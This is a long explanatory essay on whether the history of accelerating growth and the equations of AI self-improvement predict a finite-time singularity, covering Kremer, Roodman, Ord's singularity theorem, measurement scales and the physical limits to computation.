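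Their fit to the Dow Jones share index, which gave a singularity date of 2053, also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and it was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025.

Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown in population growth as the rounding-off of a singularity. They compare it to a coin spinning on a table, whose motion speeds up without limit in the equations but is stopped first by friction. The comparison is reasonable, but physicists can measure the friction on a coin, while Johansen and Sornette have no such measurement for population. They can therefore count both acceleration and slowdown as signs of an approaching singularity.

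Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, handled randomness more carefully than earlier fits, which treated each departure from the curve as an isolated error. He studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, a shock such as a plague shrinks the economy, which slows later innovation, so the effects carry forward. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories, each with a probability.

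When David Roodman ran his model of economic growth forward from 2019, an explosion to infinity was almost certain, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model also gave a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman considers an inevitable explosion implausible, though he does not think this alone discredits the model. When he adds natural resources that the economy can affect, the infinities disappear and an explosion can end in collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term and that the range of credible futures is wide.

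The model also fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. In a simplified version without randomness, his estimate of the feedback implies that an economy 28 years from infinity should already be growing by about 6.5% a year, but the world economy was growing by about 3%.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that ideas used to lead to more people but now mostly lead to higher living standards, and that women in most of the world are having fewer children. His main model has only one variable, total output, so it cannot distinguish output that supports more people from output that makes the same people richer.

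### How reliable is the ancient record?

All these fits rely on estimates for times when nobody counted the world's people. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main series has 7 million people, while another series in his appendix has 86.5 million. His four sources' estimates for around the year 1 range from 133 million to 300 million. His main series goes from 7 million to 14, 27 and 50 million over three millennia, roughly doubling each time, so these figures look like the product of a rule of thumb.

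Estimates of ancient output are weaker still, and they are partly derived from population data. According to Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad DeLong found that population growth and income per person rose together between about 1850 and 1950, and used this relation to infer missing earlier incomes from population growth. So Johansen and Sornette's findings of the same singularity in population and output are not independent. DeLong warns, in a paper on Equitable Growth's website, that agreement between old population estimates does not make them correct.

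Kremer replies that early growth was so slow that large errors in the population estimates change the growth rate very little in absolute terms. He also found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates. But his first point also means that the earliest figures contribute little. They all lie close to zero population and zero growth, so the slope depends mostly on recent centuries.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. The speedup could have been a single transition between two kinds of economy.

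Kremer's table partly supports Garfinkel. Between 1000 and 500 BC, when there were 50 to 100 million people, the population grew by 0.14% a year. In the first thousand years AD there were two to three times as many people, but the population grew by only 0.04% a year. Kremer's pattern reappears over longer spans. Growth averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.07% from then until 1600.

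Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had tested too strong a claim. Suppose a quantity Y grows according to dY/dt = cY^p, where p is the feedback exponent. Growth is exponential if p is 1, and Y reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1. Garfinkel rejects the exponent of 2 in Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimates an exponent of about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which still leads to a singularity.

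He is right about the mathematics, but the date depends heavily on the exponent. A quantity that grows by 2% a year reaches infinity in 50 years if the exponent is 2, and in 1,000 years if it is 1.05. It is hard to distinguish 1.05 from 1 with noisy ancient data, so we cannot tell from them whether history was heading for a singularity.

In Hanson's alternative, which has no singularity, hunting, farming and industry were successive periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, still describes accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. That seems fair, since the two descriptions look similar over the period we have data for. They differ mainly about the future, because Hanson's curve doesn't require a fourth period or determine when one would begin.

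### Why cities need faster and faster innovation

A different group of researchers looked for the feedback in modern cities, where the data are much better. Luís Bettencourt, the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the same country. They found that many totals follow a simple rule:

Y = Y₀N^β

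Here Y is the total, N is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. For roads and petrol stations, β is about 0.8, so larger cities need fewer per person. For wages, patents and serious crime, β is between about 1.1 and 1.3. If β is 1.15, a city with twice the population has 2.2 times the total, or about 11% more per person.

Their approach comes from biology. An animal's energy use rises more slowly than its mass, so as it grows, upkeep takes a larger share of its energy until none remains for growth. Bettencourt, West and colleagues wrote a similar budget for a city. Its output pays for the upkeep of existing residents, at a cost R each, and for adding new ones, at a cost E each:

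Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

If β is less than 1, the city levels off, as an animal does. If β is greater than 1 and output exceeds upkeep at the start, the population would become infinite in a finite time. No city can do that, so they expect the city to run short of resources and stagnate or collapse unless a major innovation changes the constants first. Each innovation postpones the crisis but leaves the city larger and growing faster, so the intervals between innovations have to keep getting shorter.

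*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) strengthened the theory by deriving an exponent of about 1.17, close to many of the measured values, from how people meet and how transport networks fill space. The exponent therefore has a proposed mechanism and some independent support, which von Foerster's lacked.

Some of the measurements are disputed. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, found that in England and Wales the exponents depend on where researchers draw city boundaries, and that many of them are close to 1. Inferring a singularity from these exponents is a bigger problem, because comparing large and small cities today does not show that a small city will follow the same curve as it grows.

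The budget equation also assumes that a city spends its surplus on adding residents. But rich cities spend much of it on larger homes, better health care and other improvements in living standards, and their birth rates are low. The link between surplus and population growth, which failed for the world as a whole, is therefore weak in cities too. The theory also gives no way to identify a major innovation in advance, so someone could explain any missed singularity by finding an innovation that came before it.

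### A failed law or a broken loop?

Sceptics take the doomsday equation as a case showing that a good fit to past data is little evidence for a forecast. The curve matched about two thousand years of population estimates and predicted the next thirty years well, then failed completely. Its constants came from the same curve it was meant to extend, and its explanation, that people cooperate, had no measured parameters.

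Some supporters of an intelligence explosion accept all this but think the loop was real and broke at one link, between output and people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's forecast, argues that richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more people, and so into more researchers. AI might restore the link by letting societies turn money into researchers directly.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) makes the argument in economic terms. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output increased the supply of labour as well as capital and technology, but it stopped increasing labour after birth rates fell. This would explain both the long acceleration in growth and the steady growth in income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. If companies could build AI workers as they build machines, labour would again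 grow with output.

This reading explains more than the sceptical one because it accounts for the acceleration, the slowdown and which link in the loop failed. It is also compatible with Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. In one version of Kremer's model, each 10% improvement in technology makes the next 10% harder to achieve, but population growth still accelerates because the number of inventors rises fast enough to compensate. Johansen and Sornette show that even with a constant population, technology and capital can reach infinity together if both contribute strongly enough to research.

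But it supports only a conditional claim. AI workers would have to replace people in nearly all the tasks that research and production need, or the remaining human tasks would hold back the rest. The AI workers' owners would also have to spend the proceeds on more AI workers, whereas people have lately preferred to spend extra income on themselves. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests of whether the economy is moving in this direction.

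Even if AI closes the loop again, the old dates of 2026, 2047 and 2052 do not apply. They came from human populations and economies, whose growth depended on how quickly people have children and how much food an extra farmer can produce. The speed of an AI loop would depend on how much research a dollar of computing can buy and how much each advance helps with the next. Researchers cannot estimate either from historical population figures, so they have to measure both in AI development itself.

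## What do the equations of self-improvement predict, and for which quantity?

To turn measurements of AI research into a forecast, researchers need an equation that links progress so far to later progress. They have proposed many since the 1980s. Most resemble the growth equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with AI capability in place of output:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of capability, k is a constant that sets the speed, and p is the feedback exponent. If A doubles, the rate of progress doubles when p is 1, quadruples when p is 2 and rises by only 41% when p is one-half.

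### Solving the growth equation

To solve the equation, we first put everything involving A on one side, which gives dA/A^p = k dt. We then add up both sides from the start, taking A as 1 at that point. For any p other than 1, the result is

A = (1 - (p - 1)kt)^(-1/(p - 1))

When p is below 1, A rises forever, but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt), and the percentage growth rate stays constant. When p is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero at T = 1/((p - 1)k), and A goes to infinity. The table shows four cases that all start with growth of 10% a year.

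| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | no finite value |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | no meaning |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value | no meaning |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | no meaning | no meaning |

With an exponent of 1.1, the solution would reach infinity after 100 years, and with 1.01 after 1,000. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through this case in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, and wrote that the singularity recedes further into the future as the exponent approaches 1 "but never actually goes away". It disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

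Economists have an account of where p comes from. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Toby Ord of Oxford University wrote in August 2026, explains how recent authors apply this model to AI. They use A for the efficiency of AI software. If the stock of chips stays the same, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The exponent is then

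p = 1 + λ - β

where λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, which are invented values. When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the percentage growth rate by 1.74 and the harder ideas divide it by 1.41, so growth speeds up by 23%. Thorstad and Yudkowsky's disagreement about research is partly a disagreement about these two numbers. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and growth accelerates.

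This version avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but Ord points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each AI researcher no cleverer than before. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since developers could also make the researchers more intelligent. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already found many growth models but a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur.

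### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity at some date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A. To see what happens in general, let the rate of progress be any function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by your speed. Adding up these times for every level from the starting value A₀ upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity:

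T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, the model has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases, because otherwise progress would stop at some level.

The function A log A grows slightly faster than A, but it fails the blow-up condition. If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows at a rate equal to itself, so the logarithm grows exponentially and A grows doubly exponentially. Starting from 2.72, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three, and it is still finite at every later date. If dA/dt = A(log A)² instead, the logarithm grows hyperbolically, so both it and A reach infinity in finite time.

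| Rate of progress, f(A) | Kind of growth | Time from A = 2.72 to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | never |
| A log A | doubly exponential | never |
| A(log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | 1 |
| A^1.01 | hyperbolic | 99 |
| A² | hyperbolic | 0.37 |

Ord suggests one reason to expect a logarithm. If A researchers, all of them AIs, learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to log A, progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, arguing that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. He also thought that nobody could obtain infinite knowledge from a finite world. This second argument is a good reason to doubt the infinity, but it does not favour a logarithm over any other form that avoids one.

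Small changes in the assumptions can change the kind of growth these equations predict. If new ideas also got even slightly harder to find, so that progress was proportional to A^0.99 log A, growth would eventually become slower than exponential. Sandberg finds a similar sensitivity in Kurzweil's model of computing, which produces doubly exponential growth because it assumes that spending on computers rises exponentially, independently of knowledge. If spending rose with knowledge instead, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

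A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a process will reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. After a year of this pattern, the measure is about 310 times larger, but the pattern can continue forever without the measure reaching infinity.

### Improvement in rounds

All these equations treat progress as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. A listener would hardly notice that delay, but a round of AI development can take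 months or years.

In his alternative model, round n takes a time T_n, the generation time, and adds ΔA_n to capability. If the generation time is constant, no rule for the gains can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date and each round adds a finite amount.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², capability A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead adds A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but capability stays finite after any number of rounds, so there is no singularity. Ord also finds no singularity in a continuous model where today's progress depends on capability a fixed time ago, so the result comes from the delay and doesn't require separate generations of AI.

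Infinity becomes possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord's singularity theorem states exactly when it happens:

A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. If both conditions hold, so that the times have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one, infinitely many rounds fit in before a fixed date, and together they raise A past every level. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.

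Larger gains per round cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In one, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

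Whether a process has a singularity also tells us little about its growth in the near future. Starting from 1, the process without a singularity passes 10^619 in its fourth round, after about 2.1 units of time. By then the process with a singularity has reached only about 3.1, and it becomes infinite only after about 100 units. The process that never reaches infinity is therefore a far greater concern for anyone worried about sudden change.

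Generation time, the length of a round, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on the size of the round's gain. Suppose that each round in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes six months, so the generation time is constant. The first round contains one doubling, so the doubling time is six months. The fourth contains more than five, so the doubling time is about five weeks, and it keeps falling towards zero as the sequence continues.

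### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The best-known example of shrinking rounds comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve in two years if twice as many computer scientists worked on it. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, money spent on computers adds researchers, who make computers cheaper, so the same money then buys more researchers.

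He wrote this loop as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and a is a constant chosen to match the four-year halving. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

Combining them gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² - 1)/2

For a large community, this is close to the growth equation with p equal to 2, so c reaches infinity at a date that depends on R. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community, c reaches infinity in under 5 years. If it buys a tenth as much, this takes about 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth, about 21.

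Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to 10,000 human brains would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million dollars forty years later. If 10 million dollars a year were spent from 2025, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036, provided that somebody had also worked out how to program the machines. He was least sure about the programming, and allowed anything from one to fifty years for a general theory of problem solving. He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark a breakdown of the equations, and he expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

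Ord simplifies Solomonoff's idea to a schedule like Yudkowsky's from 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then after another six months, and so on, so it becomes infinite at year four.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new batch of chips. The table shows the results with this minimum and with a one-month minimum.

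| Years elapsed | No floor | Three-month floor | One-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | no meaning | 512 | 262,144 |

With the three-month floor, speed has risen 32-fold at year four and 512-fold at year five. The floor removes the singularity, and growth from year four onwards is an ordinary exponential. Speed still multiplies by 16 every year, far faster than anything in the history of computing. Changing the length of the floor has little effect on speed at year four but changes it by a factor of about 500 at year five. A forecaster using this model would therefore need to know the length of the shortest possible round much more precisely than the date of the singularity.

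In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) examined how strongly computing power must depend on knowledge to produce a singularity. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, because advances in algorithms and circuits multiply each other's effects. This produces a singularity, but he decided the assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, for instance because both the number of computers and the power of each rise in proportion to knowledge, there is again a singularity, which Moravec had not expected.

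Suppose that the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. About 83 rounds take ten years and about 12,400 take twenty, but the total has no limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. Ord reports that Moravec found the exact borderline, n log n log(log n) and so on, with ever more nested logarithms. Speeds that grow slightly faster than this produce a singularity. Because the improvement does not have to be exponential, anyone who wants to rule out a singularity on this model has to argue that the rounds cannot keep getting shorter, and showing that progress per round is slowing down may not be enough.

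### The phases of an explosion

The rounds probably cannot keep getting shorter forever. Ord lists loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. But a model that only rewrites its own scaffold is likely to run out of useful changes soon, because nothing else about it improves. The quick loops cover a small part of AI research, and broader loops are slower.

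If each round improves capability by a fixed percentage and the generation time falls until it reaches a floor, Ord expects an explosion to have these phases:

- People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the rounds shorten. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
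- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each round adds 20% and the rounds shrink from a year to a month, growth speeds up from 20% a year to about ninefold a year, then holds at that rate until the ceiling takes effect. Growth looks like a runaway only while the rounds are shortening, and a singular equation would describe only that phase well. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear once the rounds stopped shortening.

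The ceiling could be much lower than the greatest physically possible intelligence. Ord suggests that the best neural network might fall well short of what other algorithms could achieve with the same computing power. Training data could also run out in fields where people have written little. An explosion might stall because the design of its first AI limited its successors. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, and we shouldn't assume that either would produce a perfect reasoner.

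Ord judges this sequence plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and he gives no dates or estimate of the floor. The sequence does replace an infinity with quantities that people could measure, such as how long a round takes and how far developers can shorten it. He also warns that ruling out a singularity would not make the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

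### What does A measure?

So far A has stood for "capability", but there is no agreed way to put a number on it. Researchers disagree even about which systems are more intelligent than others. They usually test AI on sets of tasks, but someone has to decide how much each task counts. Chollet has argued for defining intelligence instead as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that needs less training data to reach the same performance is more intelligent.

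Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of systems, it would not determine the size of the gaps between them. Ord illustrates this with chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 50 points every year, its progress is linear on the Elo scale, with a feedback exponent of 0. But its odds against a fixed opponent rise by 33% a year, which is exponential growth with an exponent of 1. Both exponents describe the same program playing the same games, so the exponent depends partly on the choice of scale.

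The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Sandberg turned one of Yudkowsky's arguments into a small model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt. People notice little difference between machines far below human level and much more between machines near it, so he modeled apparent intelligence as e^(a + bt). The machines seem to barely improve for years and then quickly surpass us, although their underlying intelligence rises at a constant rate.

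The problem affects current claims about AI. *Iron Makes Iron* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the estimate rests on Anthropic's internal index of capability. "Twice the rate" means that the models now gain points on that index twice as fast. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the index would change the ratio for the same progress.

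### Which conclusions survive a change of scale?

Some conclusions do not depend on the choice. Suppose that one researcher uses A and another uses its square. A feedback exponent of 2 on the first scale becomes 1.5 on the second. On the square root of A, it becomes 3. In general, replacing A with A^m, for any positive m, turns the exponent p into

1 + (p - 1)/m

If p is above 1, the new exponent is above 1 too. The two researchers will report different exponents, but both will predict a singularity on the same date, because A² becomes infinite exactly when A does.

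Taking logarithms is a more drastic change. It turns exponential growth into linear growth and doubly exponential growth into exponential growth, so growth that was faster than exponential may no longer be. A singularity remains, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Walsh's objection about logarithmic scales is therefore sound against Chalmers's argument, which needs only exponential growth, but taking logarithms would not remove a real singularity. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and his conclusions about singularities are the same for all similar measures.

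Generation time and the date of a particular event, such as the first time an AI system designs a better chip without human help, do not depend on how we measure intelligence. Forecasts of such events are much easier to check than forecasts of a growth rate.

Dissimilar measures of the same progress can disagree even about whether it becomes infinite. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of failing in any hour of work, and engineers reduce that chance by one percentage point a year. After four years the chance has fallen steadily to zero, while the mean time between failures, which is 1 divided by that chance, has risen from 25 hours to infinity.

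| Year | Reliability per hour | Mean time between failures (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the formula 100/(4 - t), a hyperbola with a singularity in year four. The middle column is a straight line that ends at 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical, and a system that never fails at one kind of work is not infinitely intelligent.

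Ord compares this with the infinity at a black hole's event horizon, which disappears in better coordinates, and he calls both "coordinate singularities", a term from physics. He thinks METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, could go to infinity in a similar way. The comparison with physics is apt here because in both cases a change of variables removes the infinity without changing the facts.

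The same caution applies to software efficiency, the quantity in many economic models. Even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that performance might level off in fields where nobody has a clear way to score an answer. Efficiency could then grow without bound while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

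### Is a model that ends in infinity still useful?

Sandberg discusses a paper in which the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen reject any growth model where knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date or was zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 in the growth equation leads to the first outcome, and an exponent below 1 implies the second. That leaves an exponent of exactly 1, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

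Sandberg objects that the argument demands too much, because a simplified model of a complicated process does not have to hold for all time. It may fit well for decades and then fail when something it omits becomes important. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, he notes, and physicists use both with great success away from them. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) likewise argues that such a model can describe growth rates precisely over a limited interval.

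Ord agrees, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He notes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but cover a very large range of capability. For example, suppose A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², and a second curve adds a small resisting term that makes A level off at one million. If the original equation reaches infinity in ten years, the limited curve reaches 100,000 only about an hour later than the unlimited one. The original equation is therefore nearly exact for all but the last tenfold of growth, even though the infinity it predicts is false.

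An infinity in a growth model is neither a reason to reject the model nor evidence for it. The equations of self-improvement lack the record of independent tests that Einstein's theory has, and Sandberg accepts that their plausibility depends mainly on how well they fit past growth. He adds that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting models that contain one.

The date of the infinity, T, limits how long the equation can stay accurate. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) loosely treats the singularity as a point where our models break, and an equation that reaches infinity at T must break at some time before T. Von Foerster's formula had to fail before 13 November 2026, and it failed about thirty years early. This kind of prediction is safe but weak, because the equation doesn't show how early it will fail. To find that out, forecasters need to know about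 something outside the equation. For Solomonoff's schedule, it could be the time needed to make a batch of chips. In the example above, if that takes at least three months, the schedule stops being accurate after 3.75 years and a 16-fold gain.

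## What do the limits of physics allow?

Every computation takes energy, time and space, so an equation that reaches infinity must stop describing real computers when they reach the limits of physics, if not sooner.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

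Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Cooling the computer lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

The laws of motion never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the record of its earlier value has to go somewhere else, normally into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

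As the physicist Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. That guess was wrong because a step that the computer can undo, such as swapping 0 and 1, loses no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. Landauer's limit therefore applies only to computers that erase information, as ordinary commercial chips do.

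### Speed, memory and distance

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, can make at most

2E/(πħ)

distinguishable changes a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One joule allows 6 × 10^33. Lloyd applied the formula to a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among more circuits would not help, because each circuit would get less energy and run more slowly.

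Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of radius R that contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd estimates that his computer could store only about 2 × 10^31 bits.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. A signal takes at least 3.3 microseconds, or about 6,000 cycles, to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. A larger site can do more work at once, but it cannot speed up a calculation in which each step has to wait for a result from the far end.

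Lloyd does not expect anyone to build his computer. Its memory would be at nearly 600 million degrees, and he compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even at one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. For a kilogram of ordinary matter storing about one bit on each atomic nucleus, he puts the limit at roughly 10^40 operations a second.

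### How far away are current machines?

The table compares these limits with Rubin, NVIDIA's AI chip for 2026. The figures for a one-gigawatt data centre are ten times those NVIDIA gives for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. The last three rows compare the chip and the data centre with a one-kilogram computer.

| Quantity | Limit | One Rubin chip | Doublings left | One-gigawatt data centre | Doublings left |
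|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joules per 8-bit operation (Landauer) | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 22 | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 22 |
| Operations a second (Margolus–Levitin) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 114 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 95 |
| Operations a second in ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 78 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 59 |
| Bits stored in one litre (Bekenstein) | 1.6 × 10^42 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 99 | 9.6 × 10^17 | 80 |

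Most of these comparisons are loose. The Margolus–Levitin and Bekenstein rows count all the energy in the computer's mass, and nobody knows how to use all that energy for computing. The data centre also weighs thousands of tonnes, and measured against the bound for that mass, it would have more than 110 doublings of speed left instead of 95. But one operation on 4-bit numbers takes several dozen elementary logical steps, and counting those steps would remove about six doublings.

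The Landauer row is a closer comparison, because real chips erase bits and their heat is already a problem for engineers. It relies on a rough estimate in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. Reversible chips could go below the Landauer limit.

Together, the bounds rule out infinite speed or memory in any machine of finite size and energy. Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule, which packs infinitely many doublings of computing speed into four years, must therefore fail. Its 60th doubling would take a tenth of a nanosecond, about the time light takes to travel three centimetres, roughly the width of a chip. But by then computers would be about 10^18 times faster than at the start, so the bounds still allow an enormous increase in speed.

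The limits of physics do not predict an intelligence explosion. Landauer's limit has not changed since 1961, and nobody could have used it then to work out how quickly chips would improve. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Physical limits can still cap the rate of improvement in a growth equation, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses them this way.

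### Nearer ceilings

Engineers will probably meet other limits first. Ho and colleagues, who all worked at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient CMOS chips can become. CMOS is the silicon technology in nearly all current processors. In simplified form, their model is

energy per operation = N(Q + CLV²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during an operation, and Q is the energy each one uses to switch. The other term is the energy needed to charge a wire of length L to voltage V, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre.

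Nobody knows the best achievable values, so Ho and colleagues gave each one a range and drew from the ranges at random many times. For the voltage, they used 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its current when on is then at most about four times its current when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. By NVIDIA's figures, the central estimate is 180 to 340 times the efficiency of a Rubin site, depending on whether we count 16-bit or 4-bit operations. Those figures cover a whole site rather than a bare chip, so the comparison understates Rubin's efficiency.

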